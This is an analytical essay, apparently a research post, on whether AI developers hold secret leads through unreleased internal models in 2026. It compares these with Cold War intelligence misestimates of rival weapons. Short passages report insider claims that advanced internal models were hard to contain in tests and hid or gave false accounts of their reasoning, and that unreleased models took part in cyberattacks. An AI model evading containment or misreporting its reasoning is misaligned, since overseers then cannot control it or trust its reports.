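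Even then, customers did not get every capability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, automatic filters look for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a filter triggers in one of Anthropic's apps, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. The holdback ended in June for general coding and reasoning but continued for hacking. When OpenAI released Astra, it likewise limited the model's strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. A release date thus marks the end of a holdback only for the capabilities that customers can use.

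### Model 2

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described two unreleased models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos 5. Model 2 was better, and staff were already using it heavily. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller leap than Mythos Preview.

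How far Model 2 was ahead of Mythos 5 depends on the measure. It scored 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which thezvi converts into about a month of progress. The gap was wider on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8 per cent of them, versus 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its whole research staff would score about 85 per cent.

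thezvi suspects that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal tool a full range of general skills. That is plausible, and CoBench is closer to the work that would matter for a lead in AI research. But it is an odd yardstick. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, more than its successor Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. Differences of four or five points therefore do not follow general capability very closely. Model 2's margin of 12.5 points is harder to dismiss, though nobody has published a history of CoBench scores that would turn it into months.

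Even Anthropic has trouble measuring differences in capability between its own models. It wrote that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" and that it was less confident than before about how far its models could automate research.

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. thezvi suggests that Model 2 could have been too specialised for customers or too dangerous to sell, or that Anthropic could have worried that releasing it would speed up competitors. Anthropic's explanation fits a model only a month ahead on the general index, since a small improvement may not justify the cost of safety testing and a product launch. It fits less well with Model 2's heavy use, which shows that the model was more than an experiment. Anthropic's explanation and one of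 thezvi's could both be true.

Outsiders also could not tell whether Model 2 put Anthropic in front. thezvi called it probably the best model in the world. But OpenAI was testing Astra by early August and said on releasing it that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Each company had an unreleased model that summer, and nobody has published a comparison of the two.

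Anthropic's own rules left it some freedom over when to mention Model 2. Under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it decides between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision, rather than of the model's first use. There is no deadline for a more capable internal model that isn't significantly riskier, unless Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research, in which case the next Risk Report must cover it. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026, and thezvi expects AI companies to adjust such thresholds when they become inconvenient. Some laws now also require disclosures, but Anthropic disclosed the details of Model 2 under a commitment it could withdraw.

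### What the mathematical results revealed

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both showed what their unreleased models could do but gave no one access to them. OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results in October, and Mills reports that an unreleased model helped produce them. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

These results are better evidence than a company's own benchmark scores. The Riemann proof was written in a formal language that lets a computer check every step, so outsiders could confirm it without seeing the model. They could not see how many attempts had failed, how much compute the work had used or how good the model was at anything else. The mathematician had also guided the approach. Anthropic may have specialised the research version of Claude he used for mathematics, so we cannot use the proof to estimate how many months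 ahead Anthropic's general models were.

Before OpenAI released Astra, the model had solved several open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, SiliconANGLE reported. Only about five weeks after the release, OpenAI published work from a model that customers did not have. At least in mathematics, either OpenAI had made further progress since the release, or it already had a stronger model at the time. Anthropic produced a result of comparable standing some six weeks later. The two results are consistent with both companies being well ahead of their own products, but they do not suggest that either was far ahead of the other.

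Companies also have the most reason to reveal their models' abilities in mathematics. Proofs are hard to misuse, anyone can verify them, and a company that waits may lose the credit to a competitor that publishes the same theorem first. Skill at breaking into computers or running AI experiments brings no such credit and is more useful if rivals don't know about it. How quickly companies disclosed mathematical abilities is therefore a poor guide to how quickly they would disclose these other skills.

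### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

The employees and other insiders who spoke to Mills for Axios in November 2026 said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. This could make holdbacks much longer. In tests, they said, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. People at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. One proposal was to keep the models internal and sell products built with them for business, science and mathematics.

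In the replies that Mills printed, the companies did not dispute the central point. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

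Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and the mathematical results support the claim that much stronger models exist. But readers cannot tell how many of the sources work at each company, how many have used the models, or how many are outsiders who heard about the debates from others. "Many employees" could be a tenth of the staff or most of them. Alarmed employees have more reason to call a journalist than their colleagues do, and employees who own shares may benefit if the public thinks their company has something extraordinary. "Far more powerful" is also too vague to show how large a lead is. It would have fairly described Mythos Preview in March, when its lead over OpenAI was probably less than two months.

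The article is therefore good evidence that the holdback was long enough in November to worry insiders, and that it could become indefinite.

### Reasons to withhold and reasons to show

Safety concerns caused the longest recent delays, and they can also restrict a company's own use of its model. While OpenAI worked on safeguards for Astra, it paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also paused some training, including some for Astra. A developer therefore does not always get the full benefit of a model while holding it back.

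Companies also have growing commercial reasons to withhold models. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of compute spent on AI research instead of serving customers might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Selling a model also exposes it to distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful when someone has collected roughly 10,000 transcripts and used them to substantially improve another model, and 10,000 is few for a service with millions of users. Some tools are also more useful in-house. Delaney and Acharya mention a coding assistant that Google trained on its private data and offers only to its engineers.

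But developers need revenue to pay for the next round of chips. Anthropic is now a listed company, so it has to satisfy shareholders as well as private investors. A company that hides its best work also finds it harder to recruit researchers, who generally want to join the leading company and get credit for their discoveries. Rivals' announcements add to the pressure to release. Semafor described Astra's launch as OpenAI's attempt to regain the initiative.

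Companies withhold models mostly to deny others access, and an announcement can serve many of their reasons for showing what they have. A company can impress investors and recruits with a proof or a set of test results and still keep the model to itself. This probably explains why disclosure now precedes release so often. It also implies that holdbacks could grow to a year or more without producing undisclosed leads of the same length. To earn revenue, however, a company has to give customers access to something. Anthropic's filters are one way to do this while withholding the abilities that would help rivals most. They cover dangerous subjects, attempts at distillation, and requests for help building competing frontier models, so the company can still sell most of a model's abilities.

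Some incentives do favour hiding that a model exists. A company may not want competitors to learn that an approach works, or it may fear that a government will restrict or take over the model. These motives become stronger as the lead grows. Anthropic's policy could also delay release, but for safety reasons. The company has committed to delaying development and deployment if it has a model that could automate its research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that the model was safe, or until it no longer believed that it had a significant lead. Companies may therefore hold models back longest when their rivals are furthest behind, which is the combination an undisclosed lead requires.

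### What researchers expected

In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed researchers about whether companies would release models capable of speeding up AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, including three who thought it would vary by company. This question was narrower than the one on which 17 of the 25 agreed, which also covered systems reserved for governments and was only about a growing tendency.

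Besides financial pressure, the researchers who expected release cited government intervention (seven interviews), company culture (six) and the value of customers' expertise (four) as reasons. One employee of a frontier company argued that AI developers know far less than their customers about every field except AI, so developers gain more by trading with the rest of the world than by automating everything themselves. Researchers in three interviews doubted that withholding would preserve an advantage, because of spies, departing employees and parallel discovery.

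The count of ten out of twenty is approximate because Field and colleagues had an AI model sort the transcripts into categories. They found seven of the 25 participants by searching for publications on topics such as self-improving AI and another ten through personal networks, so the sample probably over-represents people who already took the subject seriously.

Events over the following year have partly supported both sides. The interviewers asked about systems that contribute meaningfully to building frontier models, and companies have since sold models that can do this, including Fable 5, although its filters are meant to block the most direct uses. Anthropic kept Model 2, which did better on the company's research problems, for its own staff. The researchers who expected companies to sell weaker versions and keep the full ones have been the most accurate so far.

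### Which way the table is biased

The holdback table can include only models that have been disclosed. It therefore leaves out models that are still secret, which would matter most, and its intervals understate how long a company can keep a model secret. Statisticians call this right truncation, meaning that cases enter the data only once they have ended.

Truncation can make secrets seem much shorter than they are. Suppose that companies start one secret model every month, and that half of these come to light after one month and half after eighteen. At the end of the first year, an outsider would know only about the first kind and conclude that secrets last one month, when the true average is nine and a half months. Truncation affects recent years most. Among the known secrets from 2022 to 2024, GPT-4 stayed secret for about seven months and the method behind o1 for up to ten, while those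 from 2026 lasted weeks. Companies may have become quicker to disclose, as their policies and incentives suggest, but the same pattern would appear if nothing had changed, because outsiders don't yet know about a model that a company began hiding in the spring of 2026 and will reveal in 2027.

The missing starting dates also make holdbacks look too short, because several intervals are only minimums. A different selection effect makes holdbacks look too long. Models such as Mythos Preview attracted attention because Anthropic withheld them, while dozens of routine releases with short delays are missing from the table. This matters for estimating a typical holdback, but much less for estimating how long the longest secrets last.

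Accidents offer a partial check because they reveal models that companies had not announced. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that another unreleased model, which OpenAI has never publicly named, also played a key role and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model carried out one of three cyberattacks by its models during internal tests. At least two companies have therefore had capable models that outsiders learned about only because something went wrong, and there are presumably other unannounced models that never caused an incident.

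For most of 2026, the best internal model at a leading company was probably one to six months of ordinary progress ahead of its best product. Model 2 is at the low end of this range and Mythos Preview is at the high end. If Mills's sources are right, the lead may have been larger by November. The part of the lead that companies kept entirely secret seems to have been shorter, at one or two months in the cases with usable dates, but truncation makes this the least reliable of these estimates. GPT-4 shows that seven months is possible. No known holdback comes close to the several years that the strong form of the claim requires, although one that is still secret would not be among the known cases.

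## Checking for exaggeration: rivals thought to be further ahead than they were

Outsiders know little about unreleased models, so anyone who says a rival is secretly years ahead is mostly inferring it. Governments have drawn similar inferences about foreign weapons, and historians can now compare what officials believed with what existed. American officials greatly overestimated the German atomic bomb project, Soviet bombers, Soviet missiles and Iraq's banned weapons. They have also underestimated rivals, as with the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949, so these four cases can show how exaggeration happens but not how common it is.

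### Silence as evidence of a German bomb

German scientists made important advances in nuclear fission in the late 1930s, and the Nazi regime then captured some of Europe's best laboratories. Many American physicists concluded that Germany was probably building an atomic bomb and might well be ahead. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues discuss in *Book Review Roundtable* how General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, tried to find out whether they were right.

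Groves and his staff found little sign of a German bomb programme and attributed this to good German security. German physicists were still publishing on subjects that the United States censored, and the Americans decided the regime allowed this in order to look harmless. British codebreakers had read thousands of German messages without finding evidence of a bomb project, but the Americans gave this little weight because they could not see the messages themselves. Joshua Rovner, a contributor to the roundtable, adds that a unit whose only task was to look for a German bomb may have been slow to conclude there wasn't one.

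In November 1944, a team of scientists and soldiers following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg that convinced them Germany would not get the bomb. German work was still basic research in the spring of 1945. German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had done in December 1942, so Germany was more than two years behind the United States, which had feared that Germany was ahead.

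There was some reason to be suspicious of silence, since the Americans were hiding a bomb project of their own, but a country with no project would be silent too. The clearer mistake was to count both silence and open publication as signs of a bomb. Silence can only be evidence of a project if open publication is evidence against one.

### Judging the Soviet Union by what it could build

In July 1955, American air attachés at a Moscow air display counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet bomber that might be able to reach the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection published by the CIA, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how Air Force Intelligence interpreted the count. It assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many Bisons as they flew. It calculated the floor space of the Moscow factory from German wartime photographs and worked out how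 many aircraft an efficient manufacturer could produce there. It also assumed two shifts of workers, productivity gains like those of American companies, and a second factory within a few years.

These assumptions led to a forecast of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had found that the Soviets would need roughly that many to attack the United States, and analysts took the match as confirmation. But both numbers depended on the belief that the Soviet Union was building as many bombers as it could.

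Economists at the CIA noticed that the numbers on the bombers' tails ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The dates of manufacture left no time to build the missing aircraft, so the factory was producing batches of five instead of the ten that the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force objected that the sample was small and that the economists were relying on an absence of evidence. But the absence was informative, because batches of ten would have included aircraft with the missing numbers.

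Photographs from U-2 spy planes also helped show by 1958 that the bomber gap had been exaggerated. Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the agencies had projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers between 1955 and 1957. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers, so the projection was about five times too high.

### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

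The figure of 500 reappeared after the bomber gap ended. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. By the end of the year, the American intelligence agencies had forecast in their joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs as early as 1961. Kaplan writes that Air Force Intelligence had essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

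The agencies had been more accurate before the Soviet successes. According to Garthoff, their estimates from 1954 to March 1957 put the first operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. After Sputnik they changed the date to 1958 or 1959.

The table compares three later estimates of the number of launchers with the actual number, which the CIA established in the 1960s.

| Date | 1959 estimate | Air Force view in 1959 | June 1961 estimate | September 1961 estimate | Actual launchers |
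|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The 1959 estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. It was also more than two years too early, because the Soviets still had only 91 launchers in mid-1963. The Air Force's June 1961 forecast of 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966 came true five years late. The United States had been ahead since 1961 at the latest, and probably since 1959, so the error was large enough to put the wrong country in the lead.

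There were signs of the error well before 1961. The Soviets had fired only six ICBMs by the summer of 1958 and then paused. The CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical problems, but the Air Force argued that the missile worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it. In early 1960 an interagency working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. CIA analysts also asked American contractors what it takes to deploy missiles. One analyst, Roland Inlow, estimated that a force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. The analysts could attribute the lack of known launch sites to gaps in U-2 coverage, but they could not explain why there was no trace of such a large effort. In August 1960 the CIA still forecast 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963.

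The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. A CIA paper that June treated this as fact. In 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By then Corona satellites were photographing the Soviet Union, and their first successful mission, in August 1960, had produced more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights.

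The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the September estimate that ended the belief in a missile gap. By then US intelligence agencies had good coverage of more than half of the most likely deployment areas. They concluded that the Soviets had found their first ICBM too cumbersome and had chosen to wait for a better one. The Air Force still dissented, estimating that the Soviets had about 50 launchers.

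### Worst cases and budgets

Garthoff attributes much of the exaggeration to hedging by analysts. They thought underestimating the Soviet threat could be disastrous, while overestimating it would only lead to excessive precautions. They therefore leaned towards the worst plausible case, often without asking whether policymakers wanted an estimate of the most likely threat or the most dangerous one.

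This can be a sensible way to plan. If underestimating a rival's arsenal by one missile does nine times as much harm as overestimating it by one, the best number to plan for is one that the true figure has only a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. But this number is a poor guide to what the rival probably has. It also rises when analysts know less, because the worst plausible case is then further from the most likely one, so a secretive country can look stronger than an open one.

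The Air Force also had a budgetary reason to overestimate the Soviet missile force, because a large Soviet force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would operate. In August 1960 it forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, forecast 200. These interests help explain why the Air Force's forecast was the highest, but even the lowest was more than twice the true number. Companies and politicians also stood to gain from high estimates. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington, who was preparing to run for president, took up the cause.

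### Did the CIA tell presidents what they believed?

Latham (2012), in *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, tested whether errors in intelligence estimates followed the president's views. He theorizes that presidents can seldom check a report, so they judge an intelligence director partly by whether the reports fit their beliefs. A director who wants to keep the job therefore has a reason to slant reports toward those beliefs, especially if the truth is unlikely to come out soon.

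Latham collected about 300 estimates of Soviet bombers, ICBMs and submarine missiles from top-secret reports, some for the current year and others for later years. He calculated each error by subtracting the actual number, using figures that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compiled after the Cold War. He measured how hawkish each president was in two ways. One was a standard score of how conservative the president was, based on the bills he publicly supported or opposed. The other compared the words in his defence speeches with those of the most conservative and most liberal tenths of Congress. Latham used only speeches from before the president had access to secret intelligence, so the reports could not have influenced them. He then fitted the equation

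error = a + b × hawkishness + c × (years ahead) + controls

where the controls include the type of weapon and changes in monitoring over time. A positive b means that more hawkish presidents received higher estimates relative to the truth.

By both measures b was positive and statistically significant. A president who was one standard deviation more hawkish than another, a typical difference between presidents, received estimates about 60 weapons higher for each weapon type, relative to the true number. The effect was stronger in forecasts for later years, which are harder to check. It remained when Latham allowed for tension between the superpowers, and when he left out the years from 1977 onwards, when new presidents usually replaced the CIA director.

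The 300 estimates come from only seven presidencies, which makes the evidence weaker than it first appears. When Latham used percentage errors instead of numbers of weapons, the result for the speech measure was no longer significant unless he left out Dwight Eisenhower. The average error was largest under Eisenhower, who rates as fairly dovish on the speech measure. By that measure, a wish to please the president cannot explain the missile gap, most of which fell in Eisenhower's second term. The Air Force's interests and worst-case hedging explain it better.

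### Iraq, and when a false alarm is reasonable

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Latham notes that the CIA made many confident claims without credible sources inside the regime, and cites the journalist Tim Weiner's finding that analysts relied on second- and third-hand hearsay. Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors in the early 1990s, which made it easy to treat missing evidence as more deception. American inspectors corrected the agencies' claims only after the invasion of March 2003, when they found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

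People still dispute whether the White House pressed analysts to exaggerate. A Senate report in 2004 found no specific case of such pressure, but War on the Rocks points out that Republicans controlled the Senate and that people disagree about what counts as politicisation. A bipartisan commission found that the reports meant only for the president were even more alarmist than the published ones. This suggests that the agencies were not exaggerating just to persuade the public, though Latham mentions a more cynical possibility, that officials wanted the private and public versions to agree.

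In the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues, Rovner defends the American response to the supposed German bomb by comparing it with Iraq in 2003, where a false alarm helped to start a war. The Allies were already committed to destroying the Nazi regime, so a false alarm did them little harm, while missing a real bomb could have been catastrophic. They attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material for nuclear reactors, with three commando raids and 140 bombers, a small effort by the standards of the Second World War. Rovner also suspects that historians would be much harsher on Groves if he had dismissed the threat and Germany had then made rapid progress.

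This is a good defence of taking precautions, but it doesn't make the belief more accurate. A 5 per cent chance of a German bomb would have justified the raids, but it would still have been wrong to say that Germany was probably ahead. Similarly, a government may reasonably prepare for a secret lead in AI that it considers unlikely.

### Testing a claim about AI

Someone who believes that a company or a foreign state is secretly two years ahead in AI should be able to name an observation that would change their mind. If they take silence as a sign of good security and a mediocre release as a sign that the developer is withholding its best work, nothing can count against the claim.

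Silence is weak evidence of a hidden lead when most developers are silent whether or not they have one. Suppose that a project with a two-year lead would reveal nothing about it 95 per cent of the time, and that a project without one would publish nothing to rule it out 80 per cent of the time. Silence would then raise the estimated probability of such a lead from 5 per cent to just under 6 per cent.

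Inlow used a better method, working out what a large missile force would require and asking whether anyone had seen it. A company with a model two years ahead would presumably use it to improve its products, so rivals should soon need much longer than the usual three or four months to match them. If rivals still match them within three or four months over the next year, a two-year lead becomes much less likely. The lead could still be real if the company were deliberately selling weaker products, but it would then be giving up revenue, and there should be separate evidence of that.

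Analysts who estimate a rival's capability from its chips can repeat the mistake made about the Moscow bomber factory. If they count the chips and assume that all of them are used efficiently for a single training run, they get an upper limit on what the rival could have trained. But developers also use chips to serve customers and run experiments that fail. They may also decide to wait for the next design instead of building the current one on a large scale, as the Soviets did with their first ICBM.

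Impressive demonstrations also need careful interpretation. The Soviet missile test of 1957 was real, but four years later the Soviet Union had only four launchers. Similarly, an AI developer may get a remarkable result from an unreleased model long before it can run such a model reliably or on a large scale. Forecasts made soon after such a surprise deserve extra suspicion, because the agencies' forecasts got worse after Sputnik.

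It also helps to ask who benefits if people believe the claim. Developers can use a reputation for secret breakthroughs to attract investors and recruits, much as Khrushchev impressed other governments with missiles he did not have. Companies that want export controls can cite claims about a Chinese project, and people who want stricter regulation can cite claims about the companies. However, a company that wants to avoid regulation gains if officials think its internal models are ordinary. An interested party can still be right, as the Air Force was when it said that the Soviet Union had a working ICBM and would eventually have more than a thousand. But its claim needs support from someone who has nothing to gain, or from someone who loses by making it, such as a developer that admits a competitor is ahead.

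Errors about companies should be easier to correct than errors about secret state projects, because customers can test companies' products and staff move between companies. Where such checks are missing, a mistaken belief can last for years, even among people with access to secret intelligence. The fear of a German atomic bomb lasted about five years, and the belief in a missile gap lasted nearly four.

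## Checking for surprise: rivals that were further ahead than thought

American intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. They expected the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came, and they later underestimated Soviet missile deployments, the Soviet biological weapons programme and Iraq's work on a bomb before 1991. A rival that does better than expected may still be behind, so these errors are relevant to undisclosed leads only if they could have hidden one.

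### Almost four years wrong about the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, a CIA report had given mid-1953 as the most probable date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the forecast became less accurate over time. In October 1946, with very little evidence, analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that the Soviets could build one before 1953. In July 1948 they settled on mid-1953, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible date.

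Britain's intelligence committee did better, forecasting a Soviet bomb by January 1951. General Groves, who had run the American bomb programme, predicted that the Soviets would take 20 years, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. In 1945 Groves had asked the companies that built the American plants for their views. One DuPont official told him that the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things". But DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, thought the Soviets could build a plant like the American one at Hanford in "at least four or five years" if they had the basic plans. Soviet spies supplied much of that information, and the Soviets tested a bomb a little over four years later.

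Western agencies knew that the Soviet programme existed and that captured German scientists were working on it, and they traced several of the scientists through their letters home. The CIA misjudged the programme's pace mainly because it trusted its estimate of the Soviet uranium supply. The United States controlled nearly all the known ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviets did not have enough even of this low-grade ore. The analysts did not know that by 1946 the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains.

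They did have a strong clue from a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In January 1947 a source there reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity can separate uranium metal from ore, and shipping papers later showed some of it going to a known uranium plant near Moscow. With that much calcium, the Soviets could have been making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the CIA noted that this looked like preparation for two large reactors, but it discounted the idea because the Soviets did not have enough ore for them. It concluded that even in the worst case a bomb was impossible before January 1950.

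Historians disagree about the deeper cause. Steury notes that the CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and devoted none of them to the Soviet bomb. He also suggests that its analysts, most of them scientists, were uncomfortable with evidence from spies. In the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues, Timothy McDonnell stresses the lack of access, since the Americans learned the truth about the German project by invading Germany and could not invade the Soviet Union. Joshua Rovner and Nancy Gallagher blame the exclusion of outside scientists from intelligence work after the war. Lack of access cannot be the whole explanation, because the CIA had good evidence from Bitterfeld and discounted it.

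### How the Americans detected the test

The Soviet government wanted to keep the test secret so that the Americans would not speed up their weapons work, but it did not know that they were sampling the air for debris from nuclear explosions. Burr (2009) reports that an American weather plane carried filters from Japan to Alaska on 3 September, and technicians with a Geiger counter found radioactivity on them. This was the monitoring system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused all the others. More American and British flights collected samples, and the US Navy found further traces in rainwater. Laboratories worked out that a plutonium bomb had exploded between 27 and 30 August. President Harry Truman announced the test on 23 September.

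The existence of the Soviet bomb stayed secret for five days before the first sign reached the Americans and 25 days before the public heard. It could easily have stayed secret longer. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) recounts that Lewis Strauss raised the issue of detecting Soviet tests in April 1947, a week after joining the US Atomic Energy Commission. Both Groves and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer then thought the Soviets were a decade away from a bomb. The detection network began operating routinely only in the spring of 1949. Without the network, the CIA's analysts would have been no help. On 20 September, three days before Truman's announcement, they issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

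The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from the earliest date in the estimate, mid-1950, which was ten months late. The estimate's most probable date was almost four years late.

But the Soviet Union was never ahead. The United States had tested its own bomb in July 1945, so the Soviets were four years behind when the Americans thought they were eight years behind. The Americans had underestimated Soviet progress by almost four years. Afterwards the Soviet government exaggerated that progress by encouraging the belief that it had possessed the bomb since 1947.

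### Too few missiles

Belief in the missile gap collapsed in 1961, and for most of the following decade American agencies predicted too few Soviet missiles. The table compares some of the official forecasts Garthoff lists with the number of ICBM launchers the Soviets had on the forecast dates.

| Forecast made in | For | Forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
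| October 1965 | Mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | Mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

These errors range from about three years to more than six. The 1964 forecast gave nearly 700 launchers as its upper limit for mid-1970, but the Soviets had that many by mid-1967. By mid-1970 they had passed the 1966 forecast's upper limit for mid-1976. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* finds that the agencies underestimated ICBM launchers by about as many as they had overestimated them in the previous decade, though the Soviet force was much larger by then.

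Between 1962 and 1972, American defence secretaries presented Congress with long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers. In *Racing Forward?*, the nuclear strategist Wohlstetter (1977) compared these forecasts with what the Soviets had deployed by mid-1972. The midpoint of the forecast range was above the true number in only two of 51 cases, and even the top of the range reached it in only nine.

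Wohlstetter shows that the forecasts' apparent improvement was misleading. Suppose a forecaster predicts every year that a rival will add 10 missiles, and the rival adds 100 every time. The first forecast is 10 missiles when the true total is 100, or 10 per cent of the true total. In the tenth year, the forecaster adds 10 to the 900 missiles already visible and predicts 910 when the true total is 1,000. That forecast is 91 per cent of the true total, although the forecaster still predicts only a tenth of the actual increase. Wohlstetter therefore left out silos that the Soviets had already built or started, and compared only the predicted and actual additions. By this measure, the typical ICBM forecast was about a third of the true increase, and this ratio fell by about eight percentage points a year.

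Satellites photographed the silos under construction, and the agencies' estimates of how many of these the Soviets would complete by a given date were only 3 per cent too low. But the agencies misjudged how many more the Soviet leaders wanted, because they assumed that the Soviets would stop once they had enough to deter an attack. Wohlstetter thinks that embarrassment about the missile gap also played a part. In January 1964 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned Congress that recent estimates of Soviet ICBMs had consistently been too high. He then presented a forecast for 1967 that turned out to be 120 silos too low. Even the Air Force accepted the official forecast in late 1967, after the Soviets had added 380 silos in a year.

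Many of Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts repeat the same assumption about the same weapons a year later, so they are not 51 independent mistakes. He also began his count just after the agencies had corrected their estimate of the missile gap, so it leaves out their largest overestimate. In the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), Paul S. Warnke objects that Wohlstetter's earlier articles on the subject counted missiles but ignored official overestimates of their accuracy and of multiple warheads. An article in The New York Review of Books made the stronger claim that Soviet strength seldom exceeded the official worst case. That is hard to reconcile with the missile and bomber numbers of the 1960s, which exceeded the top of the range in 42 of the 51 forecasts.

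Warnke's objection has more support. In 1989 a CIA review found that every estimate published from 1974 to 1986 had overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their long-range nuclear forces. Of 17 new weapon systems, the agencies expected ten too early, six at the right time and one too late. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) also concludes that the United States seriously overestimated the Soviet ICBM force in the 1970s. Garthoff traces the alarm of that decade partly to the low forecasts of the 1960s, and Wohlstetter traces those forecasts partly to the missile gap. Analysts seem to overcorrect for their last public mistake, so it helps to know what it was before trusting their next estimate.

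By 1971 the Soviet Union did have more missiles than the United States, although the Americans had more warheads. This lead was never secret, because the Americans had been counting the silos by satellite all along.

### A biological programme without a rival

The Soviet biological weapons programme comes closer to an undisclosed lead. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments grew suspicious after an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

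During the 1980s, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, so the programme's existence was not a complete secret, but its scale was. Western governments began to understand the scale in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described an even larger effort. The scale had stayed secret for about 15 years, from Biopreparat's founding to Pasechnik's defection.

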